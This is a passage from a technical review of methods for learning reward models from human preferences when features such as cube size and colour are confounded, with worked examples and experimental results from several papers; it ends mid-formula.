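Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add one question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the preference? The person picks from a list. In their model of the answer, a feature is more likely to be named the more heavily the person weighs it and the more the two options differ in it. For a large red box against a small blue one, both features differ by 1. If neither weight is negative and the answers are about as noisy as the votes, the model gives

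$$P(\text{the person names size}) = \frac{e^{w_1}}{e^{w_1} + e^{w_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 - w_2)}}.$$

The three reward models that fitted the votes equally well had weights of (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3). They now predict that the person will name size 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, respectively. They gave the same probabilities for the pair missing from the data, a large blue box against a small red one, because the formula is the same. The vote measures $w_1 + w_2$, whereas the reason measures $w_1 - w_2$. An honest and accurate answer to "why?" can therefore replace a comparison that nobody can stage.

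Basu and colleagues applied this to driving style, with seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. The program learned preferences faster from simulated users who answered both questions than from those who only compared. Surprisingly, in a small pilot with real people, the votes themselves were more accurate when people were also asked the feature question. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, the fitted noise levels imply that people chose the better one about 83% of the time without the feature question and over 99% with it. This may be partly because the program chose easier pairs, since it looked for options that differed in only a few features. Basu and colleagues also tried letting users answer "I don't know" to the feature question, in which case the program learned only from the vote.

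### What people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gets more information from each explanation. Its example task is choosing mushrooms, each described by its texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. A person says which of two mushrooms is better, which has the better colour, shape and so on, and which features mattered to the overall choice. The reward is a sum of separate feature scores, so the program can fit it to the feature comparisons and the overall comparisons together.

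The program also treats any feature the person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeps the original winner. In the box example, the answer "the large red one, because of its size" produces a new training pair in which the large blue box beats the small red one, which supplies the missing comparison. When the person mentions one feature out of six, a single answer can produce up to $2^5 - 1 = 31$ new pairs. The program swaps only values that appear in the pair, which is more cautious than assuming that the person never cares about an unmentioned feature.

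An incomplete explanation can produce false training pairs. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 2, and colour and material 1.5 each, and prefers a box that is better in all three respects, so it scores 5 against 0. If the person mentions only size, the program swaps colour and material between the two boxes and still records the first box as preferred, although it now scores 2 against 3. The inference therefore works best when few features matter. In the simulations, the method's advantage was largest when the true reward depended on only one feature.

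Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question. The full method again learned more accurate rewards than plain comparisons did. People who also described the important features did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms. The lack of a time difference is a little odd, because people who compared the individual features without describing anything did take longer. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort. More importantly, the researchers gave the participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate a mushroom's score, so the study shows that people can explain a rule they have been given, but not that they can explain their own tastes.

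Both approaches need a list of features made in advance. The designer has to think of colour before a person can select it, and swapping colours requires a description that lists colour separately. A second experiment, about booking flights, let people write freely, but a language model then translated their sentences into a fixed list of eight features. Some preferences do not divide into separate features. The paper gives the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate preference about size, colour or bounciness.

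### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning), replaces the list with ordinary language. Each comparison comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", and each task has a description, such as "pick up the larger cube". A pretrained language model, T5, turns both into vectors. Training leaves T5 fixed and updates only the trajectory encoder.

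Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the embedding of trajectory $\tau$, $\theta$ for the vector of the task description and $\psi$ for the vector of the reason. The reward is the inner product of the trajectory and the task:

$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta.$$

The method then splits the trajectory's embedding into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

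The reward splits the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$. The first part is meant to explain the person's choice.

For an example with invented numbers, let the embedding have two axes, size and colour. The reason "it is larger" is the vector (1, 0) and the task is (1, 1). Suppose that training on confounded data has produced these embeddings:

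| Box | Embedding (size, colour) | Part explained by the reason | Remainder | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Small blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large blue | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small red | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the training pair, the large red box beats the small blue one by 5 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the person's choice a probability of 0.98, which leaves ordinary training almost nothing to correct. But when the colours are swapped, the small red box beats the large blue one by 4 to 2.

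ReCouPLe trains the encoder with three losses:

1. The reason loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, calculated from $r_\parallel$ alone. In the example the reason explains a difference of only 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so training still has cause to increase the difference in size.
2. The consistency loss limits how much the remainder can contribute to the choice. In the equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, it is the squared difference between the two remainders, here $(3 - 0)^2 = 9$.
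3. The ratio loss applies when $|r_\parallel|$ exceeds a set share of $|r_\parallel| + |r_\perp|$. It stops the encoder from emptying the remainder, which may hold other useful information about the task.

Removing the colour coordinate would reduce the equality loss to 0 and restore the right order, with the large blue box ahead of the small red one, 2 to 1. The equality loss only requires the remainders to be equal, though, so the coordinate doesn't have to be removed. If every box had a remainder of 2, the large blue box would still be ahead, 4 to 3. The ratio loss favours this kind of solution.

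The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, allows the remainders to differ but trains the reason to account for more of the preference than they do. If $\Delta_\parallel$ and $\Delta_\perp$ are the winner's advantages in the two parts, its consistency loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\frac{e^{\Delta_\parallel}}{e^{\Delta_\parallel} + e^{\Delta_\perp}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta_\parallel - \Delta_\perp)}},$$

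plus the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward. With advantages of 1 and 3, the fraction is 0.12. That is exactly the probability the model gives to the large blue box over the small red one, because swapping the colours swaps the remainders. In this example, the inequality variant does to the embeddings what the mushroom method does to the list of features. It trains on the missing comparison without anyone having to produce an image of it.

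Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few recurring reasons explain most choices. The inequality variant should suit data with many different reasons, since two trajectories may then differ in legitimate ways that the stated reason does not cover.

### What ties the word "larger" to size

The worked example assumed that the first coordinate measures size. The language model fixes the direction of "the cube is larger", but the trajectory encoder has to use the same confounded comparisons to learn which features of a trajectory correspond to that direction.

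Suppose the encoder puts redness in the first coordinate instead of size. Red boxes of either size then have the embedding (2, 1) and blue boxes (1, 1). On the training pair, the reason still explains a difference of 1, and the equality loss is 0. Every loss is the same as it would be if the encoder gave large boxes (2, 1) and small ones (1, 1). But this encoder ranks red boxes as larger, so it fails the colour-swapped test. When size and colour always go together in the only training task, the reason alone does not remove the ambiguity between them.

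A second task can remove it, if the larger box there is blue and people give the same reason for choosing it. The encoder that has confused size with redness now puts the rejected small red box ahead along the reason's direction, by 2 to 1. Its reason loss on that pair is 1.31, compared with 0.31 for an encoder that measures size. Ordinary comparisons from the second task also contain this evidence, but each task has its own vector $\theta$, so one embedding could still favour red in the first task and blue in the second. The reason is the same sentence in both, with the same vector. (This isn't a complete guarantee either. An encoder that recognised the task from the scene could learn to treat red as "larger" in one and blue as "larger" in the other.)

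Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on tasks with opposite correlations in all of their colour and background tests. Their only single-task results come from ordinary comparisons, so they do not show whether reasons would help a person who has taught the robot one task with one misleading colour.

### Swapping the colours

The main test uses a simulated arm and two cubes of different sizes, one red and one blue. The arm should always handle the larger cube. During training, that cube is red when the arm must pick it up or pull it, and blue when the arm must push it or place it in a bin. The colour-swapped test reverses the cubes' colours. For the version with camera images, Hwang and colleagues generated 500 comparisons per task, each between a run with the larger cube and a run with the smaller one. The table shows the share of colour-swapped pairs that each reward model ordered correctly,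 averaged over three training runs, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Training | Pick, two tasks | Push, two tasks | Pick, four tasks | Push, four tasks | Place, four tasks | Pull, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, all tasks together | 0.167 | 0.673 | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Reasons as an extra loss | 0.290 | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.707 | 0.987 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
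| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.433 | 0.927 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

A reward model trained on comparisons from the Pick task alone also scored 0.167. It got five out of six pairs wrong, which is worse than guessing, so a failure to learn about size does not fully explain the score. With the original colours, it scored 0.833. The two scores add up to 1, as they would if the model ranked the runs by colour alone and the two test sets were otherwise alike. For Pull, the score of a model trained on that task alone fell from 1.000 with the original colours to 0.053.

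On Pick, increasing the number of training tasks from two to four raised the accuracy of ordinary comparisons from 0.167 to 0.533. The two added tasks had opposite colour correlations, so more varied training data helped even without reasons. Reasons still made a large difference, raising accuracy from 0.167 to 0.707 with two tasks and from 0.533 to 0.960 with four.

The row "Reasons as an extra loss" helps show how much of the improvement comes from the reasons and how much from the projection. That method, adapted from the mushroom work, uses the same sentences to train the model to score the winner higher along the reason's direction, but it doesn't limit the remainder. It achieves most of the improvement on Pick with four tasks but little with two, where most of the improvement comes from ReCouPLe's treatment of the remainder.

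A second test confounds the preference with the background instead of the object. In one simulated task, Push, an arm pushes a puck to a goal. Good runs had a blue background and bad runs a grey one, while in a related task with a wall, the colours were reversed. When the backgrounds were swapped for testing, a reward model trained only on Push comparisons had an accuracy of 0.233 on Push. Training on both tasks raised this to 0.367, and ReCouPLe reached 0.713 with the equality variant and 0.793 with the inequality variant. On the task with the wall, the inequality variant reached 0.900, compared with 0.113 for a model trained on that task alone. The reasons varied here, from a firmer grip to getting the puck closer to the goal, so the inequality variant's higher accuracy on Push fits the paper's advice about when to use each variant.

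The good runs came from a skilled policy with a little random noise, and the bad runs came from the same policy with ten times as much noise, so the encoder had large differences in behaviour to detect. Even so, the reward model trained on ordinary comparisons learned to follow the background.

### Which parts of the method matter

Hwang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, using a version of the cube task that gives the reward model a list of sizes, colours and positions instead of images. With two tasks, the full method had an average accuracy of 0.872 on the colour-swapped pairs. Without the consistency loss, accuracy fell to 0.726, close to the 0.710 from ordinary comparisons from both tasks. Removing the ratio loss as well barely changed accuracy, which was 0.727. The consistency loss is therefore essential, but the evidence for the ratio loss is thin, and they did not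 report a version that dropped only the ratio loss.

The method had less of an advantage in this version of the task. With four tasks, the equality variant scored 0.773 on Pick, only slightly above the 0.707 for ordinary comparisons, and it scored lower than they did on Pull (0.860 against 0.907).

A reason for every comparison would be expensive, so the authors also tried giving reasons for only some of them, again with lists instead of images. Pairs without a reason contributed only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. These are the equality variant's results with two tasks:

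| Share of pairs with a reason | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None (comparisons from both tasks) | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| 25% | 0.783 | 0.940 |
| 50% | 0.767 | 0.947 |
| 100% | 0.820 | 0.940 |

A quarter of the reasons brought most of the benefit. This is plausible because every reason in this task is the same sentence, and a few hundred copies may be enough to teach the encoder what it means. People with varied reasons might need to explain more of their choices. Different wordings of the same reason did no harm. Accuracy on Pick was 0.820 with the single sentence and 0.867 with 16 paraphrases per task, some of which mentioned colour ("red cube is larger").

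ReCouPLe also benefited more from additional comparisons than ordinary training did. When the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, the equality variant improved from 0.733 to 0.913 on Pick, while ordinary training improved from 0.573 to 0.693. The authors then trained policies on the learned rewards, and in these list-based tasks the policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards were generally more successful. They do not report the same check for the cube tasks with images.

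One sentence in the paper's discussion of the results mistakenly calls colour the causal feature and size the distractor. The simulated user always chose the larger cube, the stated reason was always its size, and the test changed the colours.

In all of these experiments, a program supplied the reasons instead of a person. In the cube tasks, it attached the correct sentence to every comparison. In the puck tasks, it picked a reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward where the preferred option had the largest lead. It therefore sometimes gave a secondary reason, but it always worked from the exact reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's reasons may be noisy and that they tested the method only in simulation.

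### Whether people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can explain their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences between the stockings. This kind of error is especially damaging for a reward model because everyone leaves out the same cause.

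Wu ran a related experiment on the kind of comparison that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of written answers. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected answer, labelled as the one the person had selected, and the person was asked to justify the choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the person didn't object. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

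The result is a reason to be careful about how we collect people's reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons they give for their actual choices are false. Some participants who hadn't reported the swap still gave justifications that matched their original choice. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake, and they couldn't see both answers on the justification page. A robot's designer could reduce the risk by keeping both videos on the screen while the person explains their choice.

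Other evidence is much more favourable. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then rated how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights fitted to the choices. Each person's correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

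Morris and colleagues also showed observers another person's choices and offered them a bonus for working out that person's weights. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people's explanations contained information that someone else could not easily recover from the choices. A method like ReCouPLe needs such information, though its reward model has a harder problem than the observers did, because confounded choices cannot show which feature mattered.

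However, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate. The participants also had a table that named every attribute. The researchers think it plausible that people know less about how attributes influence them when those attributes are not listed so explicitly. A video of a robot arm has no such table, and the user may never have considered that the colour of the cubes could affect their choice.

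Two smaller results differ on how closely people's self-reports match what influences their choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) examined how parents choose schools. The weights inferred from their choices had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the importance they said each attribute had. Using the self-reported weights instead would have changed 16% of the choices. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), people judged written texts for signs of dementia, and the four cues that had a statistically significant influence on their judgements were all among those they said they had noticed. But that comparison is for the whole group, and only 18 of the 27 participants answered the question about which cues they had noticed.

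The harm from inaccurate reasons depends on the type of error. In the earlier box data, 95% of votes go to the large red box. Suppose the person cares only about size but names it only 80% of the time. A program that treats these answers as correct solves $w_1 + w_2 = 2.94$ and $w_1 - w_2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which gives weights of 2.16 for size and 0.78 for colour. The colour weight is too high, but a large blue box still scores higher than a small red one. Random mistakes weaken the correction but don't reverse it, as long as the right answer is more common than the wrong one.

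People may also share a blind spot about their own choices. If redness drives the votes but people say "size" 95% of the time, the program will learn to value size and ignore colour, and more answers of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the robot is supposed to learn. The people in the stocking experiment presumably did not want a robot that always fetches the pair on the right. Similarly, if someone's eye is drawn to red boxes but they need a large one for storing toys, their stated reason is a better guide than their votes. But if they really do like red and haven't noticed, the robot would learn from the reason to disregard something they value. Where possible, asking them to choose between a large blue box and a small red one would help tell these cases apart.

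## Training a reward to ignore chosen features

A user who already knows that colour doesn't matter shouldn't have to explain it after every comparison. They could say so once, and the program could train the reward to ignore colour by adding training pairs, changing the loss or removing colour from the input. Each method requires choosing which features to ignore, and the user doesn't always make that choice.

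### Recoloured copies

Take a video of a large red box, repaint the box blue in every frame, and record the two videos as equally good. In the two-weight reward from the box example, their scores differ by $w_2$, the colour weight. A tie has a target probability of 0.5, so its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(w_2) + \ln \sigma(-w_2)\big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $w_2 = 0$. It rises to 0.94 at $w_2 = 1.47$ and to 1.52 at $w_2 = 2.94$. The confounded votes only require $w_1 + w_2 = 2.94$, so they don't conflict with the tie, and the best fit is $w_1 = 2.94$ and $w_2 = 0$. A single tie is enough in principle, however many votes there are, but one tie among 10,000 votes would change the weights very slowly, and a neural network could fit it as an exception. The program would therefore need many such ties, with different boxes in different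 places.

We can also repaint the boxes at random and keep the original votes. A quarter of the new pairs then show a large blue box beating a small red one, the pair missing from the original data. The best colour weight is then 0 again. Peng and colleagues do the same with their mushrooms, but they swap only the features that the person didn't mention.

The program labels the two copies a tie without asking the user. Suppose the votes came from someone who likes red boxes and doesn't care about size, so the correct weights are (0, 2.94). The tie still produces (2.94, 0), which puts all the weight on size and none on colour. Showing the user both copies and asking which is better would avoid this mistake. An automatic tie is safe only if somebody already knows that this user doesn't care about colour.

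### What cropping and colour jitter cover

Data augmentation means changing training examples at random while keeping their labels. It was already common in training policies when *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to learning rewards. *SURF* cuts a shorter run of frames from each of the two clips in a comparison and keeps the person's choice as the label. The two runs have the same length but different random starting points. Training on them teaches the reward model not to depend on exactly when a clip begins.

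SURF also uses the reward model to label new pairs when its confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. With both techniques, robots reached a success rate of nearly 100% on a complex manipulation task after a few hundred queries, compared with about 50% without them. Neither technique stops the reward model from relying on colour. A red box is red in every frame, so cutting the clip differently doesn't change its colour, and a reward model that confidently follows colour would label the new pairs by colour too.

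Cropping each image moves the objects within it, which makes a reward less likely to depend on the exact camera position, but it doesn't change the objects' colours. Colour jitter changes them by shifting the hue or brightness of the whole image. Small shifts imitate changes in lighting but leave a red box looking redder than a blue one. If the program picks the hue shift at random from the full range, redness no longer predicts the vote.

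Even then, colour relations within the image stay the same. On the tabletop with prisms and cubes, some objects are the same blue as the goal region, and they still match it after any colour shift applied to the whole image. A reward model could therefore learn to favour matching objects. Repainting each object separately would prevent this, but it requires identifying which pixels belong to which object. Repainting plates separately would also remove the information that matters to the person who stacks them by colour.

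*A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) describes a more automatic way to choose what to alter. It treats an image region as content if the region changes when the agent acts, and trains the reward model to give consistent predictions on altered trajectories. This rule may work well for a static background, but a box's colour moves with the box, so the rule would count the colour as content.

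### Naming what should count

Listing in advance every feature a reward should ignore is difficult, so Srivastava and colleagues list the features that should count instead. In Crome, their method for scoring written answers, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) names the qualities that matter for a question. The model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of those qualities, ideally changing little else, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. Crome also creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question that neither answers.

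If $\Delta$ is the difference between two answers' scores, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \ln \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in the tie term, which would push tied answers apart, but the text makes the intention clear.)

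The equivalent for boxes would be to shrink a large red box and keep it red. Comparing the two boxes separates size from colour because the result depends only on the size weight, $w_1$. But the target probability for the larger box is 1, so training keeps raising $w_1$. Because the votes hold $w_1 + w_2$ at 2.94, $w_2$ becomes negative, and the reward model would penalise red. A tie between a red and a blue copy prevents this by holding $w_2$ at 0. A tie under an unrelated instruction is less direct, since it trains the model to ignore size and colour for some other task.

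In the experiments, every version with ties beat the version without them. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between written answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% after ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM (an earlier augmentation method) and 85.5% with Crome. On the hard chat questions, however, Crome scored 65.8% and RRM scored 69.2%. Another Gemma-2-9B model, trained to compare two answers directly, beat the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

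The best type of tie depended on the test. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On the changed answers, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style.

Crome uses a language model to select the features that should affect the reward, and trains the reward to ignore everything else. This is reasonable for factual accuracy, which nearly everyone wants. For a kitchen, the language model would need information about whether this particular owner sorts plates by colour.

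### Splitting the embedding

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, name neither the causes nor the nuisances. Their method, CausalRM, divides an embedding into a part that predicts reward and a part that must not:

1. A language model reads a question and an answer and produces an embedding $h$.
2. An encoder turns $h$ into 128 numbers, $z^c$, meant for what causes the preference, and 512 numbers, $z^n$, meant for everything else. It sets a mean and a spread for each number and draws the number at random from that bell curve.
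3. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z^c$ and has no access to $z^n$.
4. A second predictor, the adversary, learns to guess from $z^n$ which answer the person preferred. The encoder receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, so it learns to make $z^n$ useless for guessing.
5. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from $z^c$ and $z^n$ together, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.

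The full objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, reward, decoder}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \;\; L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c K_c + \lambda_n K_n + \lambda_r L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_a L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the reward, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the same loss for the adversary's guesses, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error. $K_c$ and $K_n$ measure how far the bell curves depart from a standard one, which penalizes the information that each part carries. The adversary's weight $\lambda_a$ is 0.05 and the other three weights are 0.001.

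The table compares CausalRM with ordinary training and with the better of two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. "Familiar" tests use the same kind of data as training.

| Measure (%) | Ordinary training | Better of the earlier methods | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, familiar maths | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Reward accuracy, new maths | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Reward accuracy, familiar dialogue | 70.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
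| Reward accuracy, new dialogue | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers from the trained policy, familiar maths | 67.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Reward accuracy, familiar dialogue, after training with a misleading prefix | 59.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |

The advantage is modest except in the last row. For that test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each kind. Ordinary training lost 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

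This is the closest they come to a colour-swapped test, but it is easier in two ways. The test removed the correlation without reversing it, and the training data contained many pairs in which the prefix did not identify the preferred answer. If the program added the prefix independently to each answer, only the preferred answer had it in 64% of pairs, both or neither had it in 32%, and only the rejected answer had it in 4%.

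Two further checks test the two conditions for a good reward. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a correct maths solution to a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for a reward trained the ordinary way. They also grouped preferred solutions by length, and CausalRM's average reward had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the groups. For two methods that were given length as a feature to ignore, it was 0.09 and 0.12. When the adversary was removed from CausalRM, the standard deviation rose to 0.13 and accuracy on new maths problems fell by 4.1 points.

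Confounded data would still be a problem. The adversary removes from $z^n$ whatever predicts the votes, but it doesn't remove nuisances from $z^c$. In the box data, redness predicts the votes exactly as well as size does, so the adversary pushes both out of $z^n$. The decoder still needs both, so they end up in $z^c$, where the reward can use either. The penalty on information in $z^c$ may lead the encoder to keep only one of them, but nothing in the objective favours size over redness.

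Yang and colleagues prove that their kind of split can recover the true causes if the nuisances vary enough between environments and $z^c$ does not depend on the environment. For the boxes, a second environment might be a room where the large ones are blue. The objective has no term that compares environments, so training does not directly keep $z^c$ independent of the environment. Hwang and colleagues use the person's stated reason to decide where to split the embedding, whereas CausalRM has only the votes. Those votes do come from the user, so if varied comparisons show that someone cares about colour, CausalRM should keep it.

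### Penalising a list of shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from a list of shortcuts, such as length and flattery. Simple rules measure some of them, and a language model scores others from 0 to 10. Their method, PRISM, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma(\Delta_i - \lambda_1 K_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2.$$

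$K_i$ is close to 1 when the two answers in a pair have similar shortcut scores and close to 0 when the scores differ greatly. Subtracting it pushes the model toward a larger margin on pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain. $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and shortcut $j$ within a batch of answers.

On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training of the same language model and 87.0% for the best competing method. On another benchmark, its rewards were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or flattery. But the list of scored features also includes helpfulness, which most people would want a reward to follow.

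The correlation penalty cannot separate size from colour in the box data. Every large box is red, so any reward that scores the large red box above the small blue one has a correlation of 1 with colour. The penalty is therefore the same however the total is divided between the two weights, for example as (3, 0) or (0, 3).

The penalty can overcorrect when size and colour are partly correlated, because a reward that ignores colour, as the user wants, is then still correlated with it. Suppose half the boxes are large, 80% of the large boxes are red and 80% of the small ones are blue. The correct reward, (3, 0), gives colour no weight but has a correlation of 0.6 with it. To bring that correlation to zero while keeping the size weight at 3, the colour weight has to be −1.8. The model would then prefer a blue box to an equally large red one with a probability of 0.86. PRISM wouldn't go that far,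 because its penalties are small, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ never above 0.1.

### From written answers to video

Crome, CausalRM and PRISM have only been tested on language models, and each would need changes for video. Crome needs an editor that can shrink a box without altering its colour or the way the gripper holds it. This is easy in a simulator, where a program can change one property and re-render the scene, but harder with recorded video. An unrelated instruction, such as "open the drawer", could replace the unrelated question. PRISM needs a number for each shortcut, such as the average redness of the object the arm is moving, which requires finding that object in every frame.

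CausalRM would be the simplest to connect, since it can take any embedding, including one from a video network. The amount of data it needs may be the bigger obstacle. Yang and colleagues retrained a language model with seven billion parameters on large collections of comparisons, whereas RAPL learned from at most 150 rankings. With so few rankings, an adversary could easily fit chance patterns instead of real ones.

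### Why the data cannot label their own features

Unsupervised disentanglement means learning an embedding with one number for size, another for colour and so on, without any labels. Doing this first would avoid all this, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

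Suppose the images come from independent hidden factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, with $d$ at least 2. The theorem establishes that there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have exactly the same distribution. For example, let size $s$ and colour $c$ be independent and follow the standard bell curve, and define

$$u = \frac{s + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

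Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. Images built from $s$ and $c$ can form exactly the same collection as images built from $u$ and $v$. Any method that uses only the images must return the same answer in both cases, so it fails to separate the factors in at least one.

Locatello and colleagues also used six methods to train more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. Under the theorem, a method can still succeed in practice if real images have some structure it can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) therefore concludes that such methods need either built-in assumptions or some direct or indirect supervision.

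Comparisons provide only weak supervision. A user who cares only about size has the reward $3s$, which is the same function as $2.12u + 2.12v$, so even unlimited comparisons of every possible pair would not reveal whether $s$ and $c$ or $u$ and $v$ are the natural axes. Those comparisons would still determine the reward, which is enough if the reward is all we need. With confounded data, comparisons don't determine even the reward. A tie between two copies that differ only in colour provides the missing information, because it identifies a direction in which the reward should not change.

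### Keeping two rewards and asking about the difference

When several rewards fit the data, a program can keep them all and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with several outputs, or heads, that all fit the labelled examples. On unlabelled examples, training makes the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible. Making them disagree would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still be using the same feature. The program then asks for labels where the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head.

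The method was designed for classifiers, but it also suits the boxes. Suppose one head has learned the weights (3, 0) and the other (0, 3). The program has unlabelled videos of all four kinds of box and calculates how often each head expects the user to choose the first box in each pair:

| Pair | Size head | Colour head | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
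| Large red, small red | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Large red, large blue | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Large blue, small red | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

It therefore asks about the large blue box and the small red one. If both heads seemed equally likely beforehand and the user picks the large blue box, the probability that the size head is right rises to 0.95. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 0.997. The user decides what counts as a nuisance and needs neither a list of features nor the ability to explain their choice. (If the user values both equally, neither head is right. Adding the answers to the data and fitting the weights again would handle that case.)

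Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared against water and every landbird against land. Their method was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. In their tests with complete correlations, it did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. It did less well on celebrity photographs with a partial correlation, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method that used group labels to tune its settings.

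A large blue box still has to appear in some unlabelled video, but nobody needs to have judged that video. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives some evidence that the choice of questions matters for rewards as well. Each method selected comparisons from existing data and learned from them, over five random seeds. The results depended mainly on how often the reward followed the spurious feature, which happened fairly often with every method except the paper's own, IMPEC. IMPEC selects comparisons based on how an answer would affect the ranking of the whole dataset. The paper describes its statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

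### Replacing pixels with motion

A reward cannot depend on colour if its input contains no colour information. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to real robots with a method called FLORA. A person or a detection program first marks the important regions in one reference image, such as the gripper, the object and the target. In each new video, an image-matching network finds the same regions in the first frame, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. The reward receives only the positions of these points, in coordinates centred on the object.

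FLORA learns from five demonstrations and uses no preferences. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes short programs that turn the tracked positions into a progress score $\phi$, and a numerical search adjusts their constants. The search favours programs whose scores rise steadily during the demonstrations and whose stages match labels from GPT-4.1. The robot's reward is then

$$R'_t = R_t + \gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) + \text{a bonus for new milestones},$$

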